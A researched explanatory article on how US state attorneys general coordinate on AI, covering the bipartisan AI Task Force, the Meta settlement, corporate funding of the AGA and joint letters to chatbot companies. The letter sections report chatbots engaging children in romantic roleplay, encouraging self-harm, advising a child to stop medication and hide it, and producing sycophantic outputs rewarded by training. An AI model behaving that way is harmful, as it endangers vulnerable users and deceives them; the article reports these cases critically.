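# State attorneys general and AI developers: the bipartisan AI Task Force and multistate coordination

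## How state attorneys general act together

A state attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer, who advises its agencies and legislature, represents it in court and can sue companies on behalf of the public. Attorneys general have worked together for decades against companies that do business nationwide, including tobacco manufacturers, mortgage lenders and social media platforms. They now use the same methods with developers of artificial intelligence (AI), sending joint letters, conducting joint investigations and coordinating lawsuits. Since November 2025 there has also been an AI Task Force, led by Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican. The developers OpenAI and Microsoft take part in it. Critics argue that cooperating with developers replaces enforcement or legislation. Whether the critics are right depends largely on what attorneys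 general can force companies to do and what they can only ask them to do.

### The office and its powers

All 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories have an attorney general. According to Ballotpedia's *What are the responsibilities of state attorneys general?*, voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, the governor appoints one in five, the legislature chooses in Maine, and the supreme court chooses in Tennessee. Their duties vary and include handling criminal appeals, issuing formal legal opinions, bringing civil suits on the state's behalf and proposing legislation, according to *What Attorneys General Do* by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG).

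An attorney general's most important power over AI comes from state consumer-protection law, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and lets the attorney general seek penalties and court orders. Every state and the District of Columbia has given its attorney general this power, though the statutes differ in breadth and remedies, according to the law-school materials in Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*. Because the bans are general, an attorney general who thinks a company misled people about a chatbot's safety can bring a claim without waiting for a statute about chatbots, but has to persuade a court that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. Attorneys general can also bring claims under some federal laws, such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts the collection of data from children under 13.

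An attorney general can also gather evidence before suing, usually through a civil investigative demand, which is a legally binding order to hand over documents or answers. Some states use a subpoena instead. NAAG's *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021) reports that most attorneys general have such authority and that many can require sworn statements and answers to written questions. A private plaintiff normally has to file a lawsuit and survive the company's attempts to have it dismissed before it can demand such evidence. The rules on secrecy differ by state. In North Carolina, for example, the demands are not confidential, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's guide *State AGs and Consumer Protection*.

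If the evidence supports a case, the attorney general can ask a court for civil penalties, which punish the company, and restitution, which repays consumers. Penalties often accrue "per violation", and some states raise them when the deception affects a vulnerable group such as the elderly, according to another law firm guide, Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2022). For a product with millions of users, the theoretical total can be enormous. The attorney general can also seek an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. An injunction may be the more serious threat to a company whose revenue far exceeds any likely penalty, because it can force the company to change its product.

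### The course of a multistate action

A multistate action is an investigation, lawsuit or settlement that several attorneys general pursue together. On a December 2022 panel, Attorneys General Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, with senior staff from their offices, said the term covers any case in which at least two states choose to cooperate on a shared problem, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023*. No statute creates these actions, and no central office runs them. The modern form dates to a settlement with General Motors in the late 1970s, and by 2021 the states were reaching about 25 to 35 multistate consumer settlements a year, according to NAAG's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions*.

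An action usually starts with a complaint, though not always from a consumer. *State Attorneys General* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2024) also lists news reports, other agencies, the company's competitors and the national meetings of attorneys general among the triggers. Staff from different offices serve on standing working groups on subjects such as privacy and robocalls, where they can learn that their offices are receiving the same complaints.

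A teaching exercise by Peter Brann, in Open Casebook's *Multistate Advocacy*, illustrates what happens next. New Hampshire's two-person consumer division has served a confidential demand on a large online retailer and received documents suggesting that the retailer sold customers' personal data across the country, against its own privacy terms. The division doesn't have the resources to read all the documents and rarely tries cases, and the retailer has hired an aggressive defense lawyer. So New Hampshire has to decide whether to call other states, and which ones. The states that join are Connecticut, Arizona, and Ohio, where the retailer has its headquarters. Their lawyers form an executive committee, the small group of lead states that runs the investigation for the rest.

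The invented exercise shows why the arrangement is fragile. A new deputy in Ohio worries aloud about a "witch-hunt" against a prominent local employer. Arizona's former attorney general, now working for the retailer, asks old colleagues for a meeting. There, the retailer's lawyer argues that most states have no privacy statute that applies, and asks for guidance on a "safe harbor", meaning conduct the states would agree not to challenge. Brann leaves students to decide whether the officials should give that guidance and whether they must tell the other states about the meeting.

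States that want to pool evidence also have to agree on who may see it. The 2022 panelists said multistates are slow partly because confidentiality agreements take a long time to negotiate. They also cited differences between state laws, the volume of documents, disagreements among the states and what they saw as delaying tactics by defense counsel. Once the confidentiality terms are in place, the lead states can send demands, review documents and interview witnesses for the group, then negotiate with the company. If the company will not agree to acceptable terms, the states can sue together in one case, or each can sue in its own courts while the offices continue to share work. States sued separately in this way against the credit rating agencies Standard & Poor's and Moody's over conduct before the 2008 financial crisis. Connecticut led the effort, which involved several years of litigation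 in various state courts, and the cases together settled for more than $2 billion.

Acting together mostly gives a state more capacity. A small office can use other states' specialists and reviewers, and a company that might outlast New Hampshire in a dispute will find it harder to outlast forty states at once. The company can also resolve many claims in one negotiation. Each state remains a sovereign with its own statute, courts and judgment about what serves its residents, and it can leave at any time. It can therefore refuse a deal it dislikes, which means the lead states cannot promise a company that every state will sign.

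### What binds a company

Attorneys general often send companies or Congress joint letters with dozens of signatures, and they have done so about AI. A joint letter can contain a request, a warning or a reading of existing law, but it is not legally binding. It can still be useful because the attorneys general who sign it can also investigate. In 2021 a bipartisan group wrote to Facebook, now Meta, urging it to give up its plans for a children's version of Instagram, and the company did. But federal officials were pressing for the same thing, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

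Attorneys general can also negotiate non-binding statements with companies. In August 2019, 51 attorneys general and twelve phone companies signed a "Statement of Principles" on robocalls, under which the companies would adopt call-blocking technology and help with investigations. The National Association of Attorneys General presents this as cooperation with industry alongside enforcement, and it is a loose precedent for the AI Task Force.

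A civil investigative demand only requires a company to produce information. It does not establish that the company did anything wrong, and many investigations end without a lawsuit. A settlement binds the company to the terms it accepted. If a court enters those terms as a consent judgment, breaking them violates a court order, and the states can go back to the judge instead of starting a new case. Fifty attorneys general resolved their case against the credit bureau Equifax this way after its 2017 data breach. The terms included a $425 million fund for consumers, $175 million for the states and required changes to the company's security. A judgment after trial does not need the company's agreement, but it carries the most risk for the states, which may lose, or win and then spend years on appeals.

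### NAAG, the AGA and the party committees

Several organizations help attorneys general meet and coordinate, and news reports often confuse one with another. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) is the nonpartisan association of all 56 state and territory attorneys general. It takes no donations or sponsorships from corporations or lobbyists and is funded by member fees, conference registrations and investment proceeds from past court settlements. It is not a party to any lawsuit. In multistate investigations, its staff have an administrative role and do not decide whom the states investigate or on what terms they settle.

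Many joint letters also go through NAAG. Attorneys general or their staff write the text, and NAAG organizes the discussion calls and collects the signatures. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General NAAG About Consumer Protection* explains that a letter can go out on NAAG letterhead when a bipartisan group of at least 36 attorneys general agrees. A NAAG letter therefore reflects broad agreement across the parties, while a letter from a smaller coalition may come from one party alone. NAAG has had partisan troubles itself, and some members had withdrawn by the end of 2022, when it changed its rules so that the presidency alternates between the parties each year.

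The Attorney General Alliance (AGA), a separate nonprofit, facilitates the AI Task Force. It began as a conference of 15 western states and three territories that dealt with matters such as public lands, minerals and Native American law, and by 2019 its network had grown to more than 40 states and territories, according to the AGA's *Our Mission*. It is bipartisan like NAAG, but unlike NAAG it draws most of its funding from corporate sponsors. It presents itself as a place where attorneys general and the private sector can discuss policy.

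The Democratic Attorneys General Association (DAGA) and the Republican Attorneys General Association (RAGA) are campaign committees. They raise money, some of it from companies, to elect attorneys general of their own party. Neither speaks for the states or has any authority over an investigation.

### The case against Meta, 2021 to 2026

The states' child-safety litigation against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, went through nearly every stage described above. It grew out of 2021 newspaper reports, first in *The Wall Street Journal*, based on Meta's internal documents. Attorneys general from eight states led the investigation: California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont. In October 2023, 42 attorneys general sued, nine separately in their own states and 33 in a single complaint in federal court in California. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta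 reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, counts 29 states in the federal case, so the joint group had apparently shrunk by four before the end.

The states accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 in violation of COPPA. In June 2026, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Meta's request to throw out the claims before trial, finding factual disputes over deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about its youngest users. The trial opened in Oakland on August 18. The California Attorney General's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026) named California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as the states that would litigate it. According to the privacy advocacy group EPIC, much of their evidence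 came from Meta's own research and communications, which the states obtained through discovery. Meta had warned that damages could exceed $1.4 trillion, roughly its entire market value.

The two sides announced a settlement on August 26, eight days into the trial. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 participating attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and Puerto Rico. The judge approved the deal the same day for the 29 states in her court, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

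Under the settlement, Meta must by default limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts, offer a feed without personalized recommendations and strengthen its age checks. An injunction bars it from making misleading statements about its safety features. An independent auditor with access to company data and staff will report to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general, and the courts retain the power to enforce the terms (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Most obligations last ten years, but the time limit and night block initially last five. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Individuals and school districts keep their own claims against the company but gain no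 right to enforce the settlement.

The agreement with the 51 attorneys general provides for up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Meta (2026) cites about $18 billion and 52 attorneys general because it includes a separate deal with Texas for more than $1 billion. By Meta's count, about $12.7 billion is guaranteed, and the remaining $5.3 billion is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and each pay a matching sum. Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, compared the announcements and found that the District of Columbia's attorney general put the guaranteed part at $12.1 billion and Connecticut's at $12.19 billion. Texas probably accounts for most of the gap between their figures and Meta's. Even the full $17.1 billion, spread over ten years, is less than one percent of Meta's 2025 revenue per year.

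Florida and New Mexico also stayed out. Florida had helped lead the original investigation, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the settlement a "weak payoff attempt" (Eastman, 2026, *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm*). New Mexico had sued on its own, and earlier in August it won a judgment of nearly $1 billion, far more than the $353 million that Virginia, which has about four times as many people, expects from the settlement. New Mexico's result makes it harder to argue that a small state must join a coalition to get a large recovery. It does not show that every state would have done better alone, since a judgment can be appealed and a weaker case might have won nothing.

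## The AI Task Force of North Carolina and Utah

About five years passed between the newspaper reports about Meta and the states' settlement with the company. Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown wanted to start earlier with AI. On November 13, 2025, they announced a task force that would work out safeguards with developers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined at the launch. More than a year later, there is no public record of any safeguards from the task force. Years before it existed, critics were already accusing its host, the corporate-funded AGA, of selling access to attorneys general.

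### The launch

The two offices published nearly identical announcements. In the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025), Jackson justified the task force by saying, "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait." Brown spoke of freedom from manipulation by powerful technologies and of preventing abuses before they happen. Deseret News reported that in a joint video, Jackson also mentioned deepfakes and cloned voices that trick people into handing over money or private information.

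The founders gave the task force three jobs. It would work with law enforcement, experts and others to identify emerging problems, so that attorneys general are prepared. It would develop "basic safeguards" for AI developers to follow, with particular attention to children. It would also serve as a standing forum in which attorneys general could track the technology and coordinate their responses. The Utah Attorney General's version has the same list. Neither version includes a draft safeguard, a deadline or membership rules.

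The companies' statements were friendly and general. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said state attorneys general have a key role in making sure AI earns people's trust. Kia Floyd, who runs state government affairs at Microsoft, said the partnership could promote both innovation and consumer protection. Neither promised that their company would adopt any safeguards the group produced.

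The AGA, which facilitates the task force's work, had already hosted many conversations about AI between attorneys general and companies, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*.

Any safeguards from the task force will be voluntary, Duffy reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft team up with state law enforcers on AI safety* after interviewing Jackson for CNN. Jackson's answer to the objection that companies could ignore them was that this is not "a group of think tanks coming together" to write principles. An attorney general can demand a company's documents and sue, while a think tank can do little more if a company ignores its published recommendation. Officials from several states who have followed the same problem in the same forum can also join forces more quickly when a product harms people.

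A voluntary safeguard could also have some legal effect through ordinary consumer-protection law. If a developer falsely told customers that it followed the safeguard, an attorney general could argue that the claim was deceptive. This argument works only if the safeguard is in writing and the developer has publicly promised to follow it.

The founders did not say in the announcement whether attorneys general would also meet without the companies. Officials are unlikely to plan a case at the standing forum if the developer they may sue is present.

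### The public record since the launch

Jackson and Brown expected other states and AI companies to join. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of any joining or of the task force meeting. In May 2026, the Attorney General Alliance's *AI Task Force* page listed the same three jobs announced at the launch and named only the two co-chairs. The Alliance's *Initiatives* page still listed the task force in late November 2026.

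The AGA's 2026 annual meeting in Sea Island, Georgia, would have been a natural place for the task force to present results. Kelley Drye (2026) described AI as a major enforcement priority at the meeting and summarized panels on pricing, privacy and relations with companies, but reported nothing from the task force. PYMNTS's *State AGs Form Bipartisan Task Force To Support Guardrails Around AI* (2026) only repeats the news of November 2025, although it is dated April 30, 2026, and puts the launch in the previous week.

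The task force may still have been active, since attorneys general often work confidentially. Officials could have learned a good deal from private calls with OpenAI's engineers, and they could identify problems and maintain a forum without publishing anything. Unpublished safeguards seem less likely to work, because developers outside the task force cannot follow rules they have never seen, and parents cannot check whether a chatbot meets them.

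Utah co-chairs the task force but has still confronted OpenAI. In August 2026 it joined a coalition demanding that the company halt tests that had led to hacking until it could show it could run them responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), who led the coalition.

### Washington State's task force

Washington State has its own AI task force, unrelated to the one led by Jackson and Brown, and it left a much fuller record. The state legislature created it in 2024 and put the attorney general's office in charge. The office names all 19 members, who included two legislators from each party, a police chief, a computer scientist, a policy director from Microsoft, and representatives of the state labor federation and the American Civil Liberties Union. Anyone can watch recordings or read minutes of many of its meetings.

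The task force's eight subcommittees held more than 75 meetings, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General (2026). They sent draft recommendations to more than 300 outside groups and people for comment, and the full task force then voted in public. It made eleven recommendations in three reports, the last in July 2026. Lawmakers introduced bills on eight of the recommendations and have so far enacted four in whole or in part. The new laws cover companion chatbots, the use of AI by police, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and transparency when health insurers decide whether to approve treatment in advance.

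The task force may not deserve credit for all four. It voted to recommend regulating companion chatbots only at its final meeting, in April 2026, so the lawmakers may have acted first on that subject.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Jackson and Brown. Washington's legislature required reports, while the AI Task Force has no legal duty to publish anything. Washington's members advised lawmakers, who can turn a report into a statute. Jackson and Brown want companies to change products that people use in every state, and companies may speak more freely in private about a product's faults. Still, Microsoft let an employee serve on a body that met and voted in public. Washington's task force also published its first report about five months after its first meeting, so a group like this does not need years to produce one.

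### The case for talking to developers early

One practical reason for attorneys general to talk to developers before there is a case is to learn how the technology works. A consumer-protection lawyer may know that a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice without knowing whether the fault lay in the model's training, a missing filter or a failed age check. The developer is usually better placed to find out. Kelley Drye reported an example from another industry at the AGA's 2026 meeting, where a grocery company's representative described teaching attorneys general's offices about grocery pricing, including the industry's profit margins of roughly 2 percent. Learning from companies this way also carries a risk, because the grocery company chose what to teach.

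Speed is another reason, since a lawsuit can last longer than the product it concerns, while a company that agrees there is a problem can change its chatbot in days. Officials also need to know whom to call. Tim Griffin, the attorney general of Arkansas, said at the same meeting that "99% of engagement should be relationship building." Panelists advised companies to get to know an office's staff too, since staff tend to stay longer than elected officials.

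Treg Taylor made a similar argument in 2025, when he was Alaska's attorney general and the AGA's chair. In KTOO's *Alaska's attorney general flew to South Africa and France*, he said that relationships with experts and company officials had helped him and his colleagues solve problems without "long, nasty and expensive" litigation. Avoiding litigation saves a small office time and money. But a company can want to avoid it for reasons unrelated to the public interest, and outsiders can't judge the terms of a settlement reached in a private conversation.

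Lawyers for companies also see advantages. Regulatory Oversight, a blog by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, told AI developers that the task force was a chance to reduce their regulatory risk by engaging with states early in a system's design. Kelley Drye concluded from the 2026 meeting that companies do best when they build relationships with attorneys general before a crisis. If that is true, it could be because those companies fix problems sooner, or because officials go easier on people they know. Both firms represent companies in dealings with attorneys general, and both sponsored the AGA in 2023, so they have an interest in recommending this kind of contact.

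### Corporate money and the AGA

Christopher Toth, who stepped down as executive director of NAAG in June 2022, attacked the AGA in his retirement letter. He wrote that it "seems to exist for no other reason than to provide access" to attorneys general for lobbyists and corporations, including some that the states were investigating or suing. He also alleged that donors "essentially buy programming" at its meetings. Axios' *State AGs' corporate cash cow* published parts of the letter and a response from Tom Miller of Iowa, then NAAG's president, who said that Toth had spoken only for himself and that both organizations play important roles.

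The AGA's accounts support what Toth said about its dependence on companies, although he had run a competing organization and was not neutral. Axios found that sponsorships supplied nearly two-thirds of the AGA's revenue in the year to June 2019 and more than half in the following year. A 2025 CNN investigation found that they brought in nearly $27 million between 2019 and 2023. Alaska pays only about $10,000 a year in dues, and Taylor acknowledged that dues make up a very small part of the budget.

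The Attorney General Alliance's sponsorship brochure for 2023 sets out what the money bought:

- A "gold" sponsor paid $20,000 a year and received three places at events.
- A "legacy" sponsor paid $150,000 or more and received 30 places.
- Depending on their level, sponsors could also join working groups, propose speakers or white papers, and attend invitation-only events.

Some companies paid far more. In 2021 the AGA's internal documents placed Amazon in a circle that required $500,000, CNN found.

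The Attorney General Alliance's (AGA) 2023 list of sponsors included Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, but not OpenAI. There is no later public list, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has since become a sponsor or whether Microsoft still is one. According to the AGA's *Sponsorship* page, outside organizations must be sponsors to take part in any of its meetings and events. If this rule covers the AI Task Force, OpenAI has to pay to take part. The AGA has not publicly announced an exception for the task force.

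The same rule makes it harder for people with less money to be heard. Tom Jones, who heads the American Accountability Foundation, a conservative group that has criticized the AGA, told KTOO that those who want tougher scrutiny of companies cannot afford tens of thousands of dollars a year for time with attorneys general. That is probably true of most parents' groups and small charities, but some law firms that make their living by suing companies can afford it. Edelson and Cohen Milstein were also among the 2023 sponsors.

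### The trips

Much of the criticism concerns travel. In 2023 about a dozen attorneys general went to South Africa with the AGA on a trip that included a safari, wine tours and a stay at a five-star hotel. The guest list included lobbyists and lawyers for companies such as Uber, Amazon and Pfizer. The companies had given the AGA large donations, and the attorneys general traveled free, CNN reported. In 2024 about two dozen went to Normandy. The AGA offered each a $15,000 flight allowance, and the schedule had four hours of business meetings and more than two days of ceremonies and sightseeing, KTOO reported.

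The South Africa trip came two months after 17 states and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon over alleged monopoly practices. A senior member of Amazon's policy team was on the attendee list, and text messages suggest that several attorneys general from the states suing Amazon had accepted invitations. CNN got the records from Jones's group and confirmed details independently. The records do not show whether anyone discussed the lawsuit.

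Taxpayers can have trouble learning about such trips. In Alaska, Taylor reported his in a financial disclosure that regulators release only on request, and his department withheld the more detailed records. In Utah, a state auditor found in January 2025 that Brown's predecessor, Sean Reyes, had not been "reasonably transparent" and had left several AGA trips undisclosed. Reyes replied that the auditors had found no misuse of public money. The trips to South Africa and Normandy took place before Jackson and Brown took office in January 2025.

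The AGA denies that it sells influence. Its deputy director, Tania Maestas, told CNN that the AGA has nothing to do with the states' litigation, that many of its speakers come from groups that have never donated, and that being in the same room as someone "is not influence." She said even the wine tours and the game reserve had an educational purpose, such as learning about farming and the trade in endangered species. Kwame Raoul of Illinois credited the AGA with valuable training and more effective enforcement. Taylor pointed out that states have sued major sponsors, including Amazon and Pfizer, but conceded that the trips would have to change if they were putting people off the organization's other work.

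### Gifts to the party committees

AI companies also give to the two parties' campaign committees for attorneys general, DAGA and RAGA. *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (Moore, 2026) reports that technology companies that develop AI models have given the two committees more than $2 million since the start of 2025. More than half of that came in the few months before the article appeared in July 2026. In the second quarter of that year, Google gave each committee $250,000, Meta $200,000 and Amazon $125,000. Anthropic gave $250,000 to RAGA.

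OpenAI has given DAGA and RAGA $275,000 since 2025. DAGA received $75,000 in April 2025 and $125,000 in March 2026, four months after the task force's launch, and RAGA received $75,000 in May 2025. Microsoft gave DAGA $52,500, which Moore describes as comparable to past years. The committees of both co-chairs' parties have therefore taken money from OpenAI, though Moore does not report any gift to Jackson or Brown personally.

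In 2025, OpenAI also needed approval from two Democratic attorneys general, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, to restructure its business. They approved the restructuring in October, after pressing the company for changes. The timing of the April gift looks bad but does not show that the money affected their decision. Elon Musk's company xAI gave DAGA $25,000 in May 2026 while it was suing Bonta over a California law and he was investigating its chatbot. Neither committee answered Moore's request for comment.

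### Access and decisions

The records leave little doubt that companies pay for access to attorneys general. The AGA has sold it at published prices. Troutman Pepper Locke, one of the buyers, tells clients that events held by associations of attorneys general, including the AGA, DAGA and RAGA, are a good place to talk to attorneys general directly about "specific client concerns."

Showing that the money has changed an official's decision is much harder, and some cases point the other way. Meta sponsored the AGA in 2023 and gave to both party committees in 2026, yet still ended up owing the states billions of dollars. Raúl Torrez, the AGA's chair in 2026, is the attorney general of New Mexico, which took Meta to court on its own and won. Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, a year after RAGA had accepted the company's money.

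These cases show that sponsors and donors can't count on being left alone. They are weaker evidence against subtler influence, because there is no public trace when an office decides not to open an investigation or softens a demand after a friendly call. Measuring such influence would require comparing how states treat sponsors with how they treat similar companies that don't pay. Neither the AGA's critics nor its defenders have offered that comparison.

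## Joint letters to AI companies and to Congress

Joint letters are easier for outsiders to examine than private contact between companies and attorneys general, because the text and signatures are public. In 2025 and 2026, attorneys general wrote to chatbot companies about user safety. They also asked Congress to leave state AI laws alone and, later, to regulate AI at the federal level. Jackson and Brown, the task force's founders, signed most of these letters while they were also cooperating with developers.

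### The August 2025 letter on chatbots and children

On August 25, 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent 13 companies a letter from 44 attorneys general. The recipients included OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and smaller firms that offer chatbot companions, such as Character Technologies and Replika. Jackson and Kwame Raoul of Illinois, both Democrats, led the letter with two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Alan Wilson of South Carolina. Brown also signed it.

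The immediate cause was a leak of internal Meta documents, which showed that the company had approved AI assistants that could "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. Many of the same officials had already complained to Meta in May about chatbots with celebrity personas that exposed children to sexual content. Nearly a billion people were using Meta's assistant each month, according to the May letter, which the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published. The August letter also cited two lawsuits against other companies, one alleging that a chatbot had steered a teenager toward suicide and the other that a chatbot had suggested a teenager kill his parents.

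The attorneys general argued that companies profit from children's use of their products and so have legal obligations to them as consumers. They added that some of the conduct appeared to break state criminal laws, and that a company cannot excuse it by saying a machine did it. They did not name a statute. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), Skrmetti said the Meta documents mattered so much because an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but here people running a company had adopted guidelines that authorized grooming. A written policy is useful evidence because it shows that employees considered the conduct and allowed it. The officials had no such evidence against the other twelve recipients.

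The attorneys general set no deadline and listed no measures. They asked companies to look at children "through the eyes of a parent" and warned that any company that knowingly harmed children would answer for it. The National Association of Attorneys General acknowledged in its announcement that the letter did not propose specific enforcement actions.

### The December 2025 letter on sycophantic and delusional outputs

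The next letter to the same 13 companies was much more detailed. Forty-two attorneys general signed it on December 9, 2025, less than four weeks after OpenAI and Microsoft joined the AI Task Force. Two Republicans, Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania and JB McCuskey of West Virginia, and two Democrats, Matthew Platkin of New Jersey and Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts, led the letter. Brown signed it, so he was warning the task force's two corporate partners that they might be breaking the law. Jackson did not sign, and neither did the attorneys general of California and Texas. We can infer little from a missing signature, because an office can have many reasons not to sign, including an investigation of its own.

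The Iowa Attorney General (2025) published the full text, which defines both main terms. Sycophantic outputs come from a model that single-mindedly pursues the user's approval, for example by flattering people, fueling their anger or urging impulsive actions. Delusional outputs are "either false or likely to mislead the user", and include replies in which a chatbot presents itself as human. The second definition is so broad that, taken literally, it covers a chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong.

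The attorneys general cited news reports and court papers that linked chatbots to six deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California, and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They also listed cases of poisoning, domestic violence and hospitalization for psychosis. In one conversation with a child account, a chatbot advised the user to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from their parents. Most of the examples came from journalists, families or an advocacy group, although many of the offices had also received similar complaints. The examples show a pattern that deserved investigation, but they do not establish that a chatbot caused any particular death.

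The attorneys general blamed part of the problem on a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's replies, and the developer trains the model to produce replies that earn high ratings. Because people often like to hear that they are right, this training can reward agreement over accuracy. The attorneys general cited research on this effect and OpenAI's acknowledgment in May 2025 that sycophancy can raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. That acknowledgment could make it harder for a company to argue in court that it did not know about the risk.

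The letter mentions four kinds of legal duty that companies may have violated:

- warning users about risks
- keeping defective products off the market
- avoiding unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices
- protecting children's privacy online

The attorneys general also raised possible crimes, such as encouraging violence, pressing someone toward suicide and giving mental health advice without a license. The criminal theory looks harder to prove because many crimes require a particular state of mind, and the attorneys general did not explain whose state of mind would count when a model wrote the words.

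### Three of the sixteen demands

The attorneys general listed 16 changes, asked each company to commit to them by January 16, 2026, and requested meetings. The list is far more specific than anything the AI Task Force has published, and three of the demands show how much work complying would involve.

One was a recall procedure for models whose dangerous outputs a company cannot stop. A developer would have to decide in advance how much harm justifies a recall, give someone the authority to order it, and keep an older model ready as a replacement. This is feasible for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. A recall is much harder if the developer has released the model for download, as Meta has with some of its models, because the developer cannot delete other people's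 copies.

The attorneys general also demanded independent testing. Academics and civil society groups would be able to examine a model before its release and publish their findings without the company's approval. Auditors would also examine the models, and state and federal regulators could review the auditors' work. A developer would have to promise not to retaliate against these outsiders and accept that a damaging report might appear just before a launch. The letter contains no rules to protect trade secrets or to keep testers from publishing instructions for misuse, though developers would probably want them.

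The third was a public log of incidents and of what the company did about them. The letter suggests a response within 24 hours for high-risk outputs. When a company found sycophantic or delusional outputs, it would also have to publish the specific changes it made to its training data, fine-tuning and tests. To find such outputs, it would need to scan many private conversations, which could create a privacy problem. It would also need a narrower definition of "delusional", or the log would fill with ordinary factual mistakes.

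Outsiders could check whether a company had published a log or allowed independent testing. Some of the other demands are harder to verify. For example, the attorneys general told companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", but a company could redraw its organization chart and leave the same people making the same decisions.

### The companies' answers

The public replies were polite but contained few commitments. After the August letter, Replika said it shared the attorneys general's concern and had designed its product only for adults, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. The company cited its age checks at sign-up, content filters and reporting tools, but announced no new measures. Meta did not immediately respond to 404 Media.

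In December, OpenAI said that it was reviewing the letter and that it shared the attorneys general's concerns. It said it was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognize distress and direct people to real-world help, but did not commit to any of the 16 changes. *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) reported that Microsoft declined to comment and that Google and Character Technologies did not answer before publication. No company appears to have published a formal reply to the letter, which set a January deadline. The companies may have replied privately, since the attorneys general told them to email their answers to four officials.

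Even if a company improved its chatbot in the following months, the change would be hard to attribute to the letters. Families were suing, journalists were publishing leaked documents, and OpenAI said its safety work was already under way. The evidence would be stronger if a company adopted one of the more unusual demands, such as the 24-hour response time, soon after the deadline and cited the letter as the reason.

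The letters may be more useful in later lawsuits. They document that companies received a warning and had a chance to change course, which could make a state's case more persuasive to a judge, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. Gizmodo's example is a 2017 letter in which 37 attorneys general warned insurers about fueling the opioid crisis. West Virginia, one of the 37, sued UnitedHealth in December 2025 over what appeared to be related issues.

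### The fight over preemption

Attorneys general have been writing to Congress about AI since at least September 2023, when 54 of them asked it to study the technology's harm to children, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *54 Attorneys General Call on Congress to Study AI* (2023). In May 2025, 40 attorneys general, including Jackson, wrote to oppose a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws, which House Republicans had put into a budget bill.

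The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. It targeted laws written specifically for AI and did not appear to affect general laws that apply equally to other products, according to Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*. On that reading, attorneys general could still have sued a chatbot company for deceiving consumers. They stood to lose mostly the new AI rules that their legislatures had passed or might pass. Their opposition is therefore some evidence that they wanted legislation as well as freedom to use their existing powers.

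The Senate rejected the moratorium that summer by 99 votes to 1. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025) credits the attorneys general with having "successfully defeated" it. They probably helped, but state lawmakers of both parties had also campaigned against the measure, as Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) noted. The margin suggests that the moratorium might have failed without the letter.

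The idea of blocking state AI laws returned in November 2025, when President Trump called for a single federal standard and asked Congress to block those laws through the annual defense bill. On November 25, twelve days after announcing the task force, Jackson and Brown joined John Formella of New Hampshire, a Republican, and Letitia James of New York, a Democrat, in leading a letter from 36 attorneys general against the proposal. By then states had passed laws on sexual deepfakes, deceptive election material, rent-setting algorithms and spam calls, and the officials argued that a federal ban would stop states from responding quickly to new risks, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. They offered to work with Congress on federal rules. In a separate letter on the moratorium, *Attorney General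 Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, Colorado's attorney general asked for "clear, enforceable guardrails" that attorneys general could uphold.

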